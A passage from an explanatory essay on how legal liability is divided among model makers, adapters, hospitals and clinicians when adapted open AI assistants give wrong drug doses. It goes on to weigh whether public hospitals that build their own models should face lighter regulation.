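| Maker of the base model | The original training and the licence | It hid a defect it knew about |
| Adapter | Local training data, retrieval and the stated purpose | It trained the model on an outdated dosing table |
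| Hospital | The choice of tool, current documents, staff training and monitoring | It kept the assistant running after reports of wrong doses |
| Clinician | The decision about the patient | The doctor prescribed a dose that a competent colleague would have questioned |

A court can hold more than one party liable. In practice, the maker of the base model is the hardest to hold liable. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B, the base of the Brazilian model, under a standard open-source licence that supplies it "as is", without a warranty, and did not sell it as a medical product. Whoever adapts such a model for a medical purpose therefore takes on most of the responsibility for showing that it is fit for that purpose.

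The EU's new Product Liability Directive will strengthen the patient's position. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Developers who supply open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds the software into its own product can be liable for the resulting defects. A court may have to decide whether a technology company that releases a free model is acting commercially.

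A hospital that adapts an open model itself falls under two rows of the table. It has no supplier to repair faults or share the cost of a claim, and it must produce the technical evidence a supplier would otherwise provide. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes an organisation that makes a product for its own use, although how this applies to a public hospital that charges patients nothing is less clear. The AI Act offers limited help. It requires makers of open general models to publish a summary of their training content, but exempts most of them from giving adapters the more detailed documentation that makers of closed models must provide.

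Small changes can also shift responsibility. If a hospital, rather than an individual doctor, decides to use a CE-marked product for a new purpose, this counts as making an in-house device under the MDCG guidance. Suppose a company sells a tool for adult drug doses and the hospital instructs staff to use it for children as well. The hospital has to justify and test that use itself, even if it has not changed any of the tool's parameters.

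The clinician's position seems simpler, because courts generally compare a doctor's decision with what a competent colleague in the same system would have done, and advice from a model does not change that standard. A French doctor who skipped the legally required test for brain death because a model had followed American practice would still have broken the law. Tan likewise holds that in Singapore the doctor remains responsible for the clinical decision, even if an agent coordinates the rest of the care.

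This rule protects patients from doctors who hand over their judgement, and it gives doctors a reason to reject foreign advice. It works less well as the main safeguard. The doctors in the Romanian example ask about 1,000 questions a week, so if a proper check of each answer takes five minutes, checking them all would take about 83 hours. The doctors would probably skip most of the checks, and if they didn't, the assistant would save them little time. They also can't spot some errors, such as those in Hungarian instructions that they cannot read.

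A fairer division would hold clinicians responsible for what they could reasonably have noticed, and the adapter or hospital for the rest. For example, a doctor should notice a tenfold overdose of a common drug. But if the assistant cites a guideline that looks current but that the hospital forgot to replace, the hospital is mainly at fault. As these tools improve, clinicians may also have to explain to a patient's lawyer why they dismissed a correct warning recorded in the log.

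### Should public hospitals have lighter rules?

The case for regulatory exemptions for models that hospitals build themselves is strongest where the market is small. A company may not think it worthwhile to certify a medical assistant in a language with few speakers, so patients could end up with a poorer foreign product or none. A public hospital has the local records and doctors to build one, and it does not profit from sales. Registration also takes time, and because guidelines and base models change often, a slow procedure can delay the correction of a known error.

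Sharing tools can also save effort. According to Tan, Singapore built a common platform so that hospitals would not each have to solve the same problems of security, testing and deployment. One thorough test of a shared tool may protect patients better than 20 hurried tests by hospitals with little expertise.

A wrong dose is equally harmful whether a company or a hospital made the software. A hospital that builds a model, approves it and investigates its failures is judging its own work, and staff who spent two years on the project may be reluctant to stop it. The gaps that Bian and colleagues describe would matter most under light rules, because no outside assessor would check whether a hospital had tested its model. The German Medical Association also warns of legal uncertainty and reduced patient safety if devices lose the AI Act's protections.

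A sensible exemption would remove the parts of registration that mainly serve commerce and keep the requirements for evidence. The European requirement for a public declaration is a good start, but the declaration could also list the languages tested, the guidelines used and the date of the last full test. Someone outside the project should also read the results before launch.

Exempting a model from regulation is also riskier when more hospitals use it. A model that makes 50 severe errors a year in one hospital will make about 2,500 across 50 similar hospitals, and one faulty update will reach all of them on the same day. Light rules are therefore easier to defend for a tool that one hospital's own doctors use than for a model that serves a whole country, even though the national project has a stronger claim to public support.
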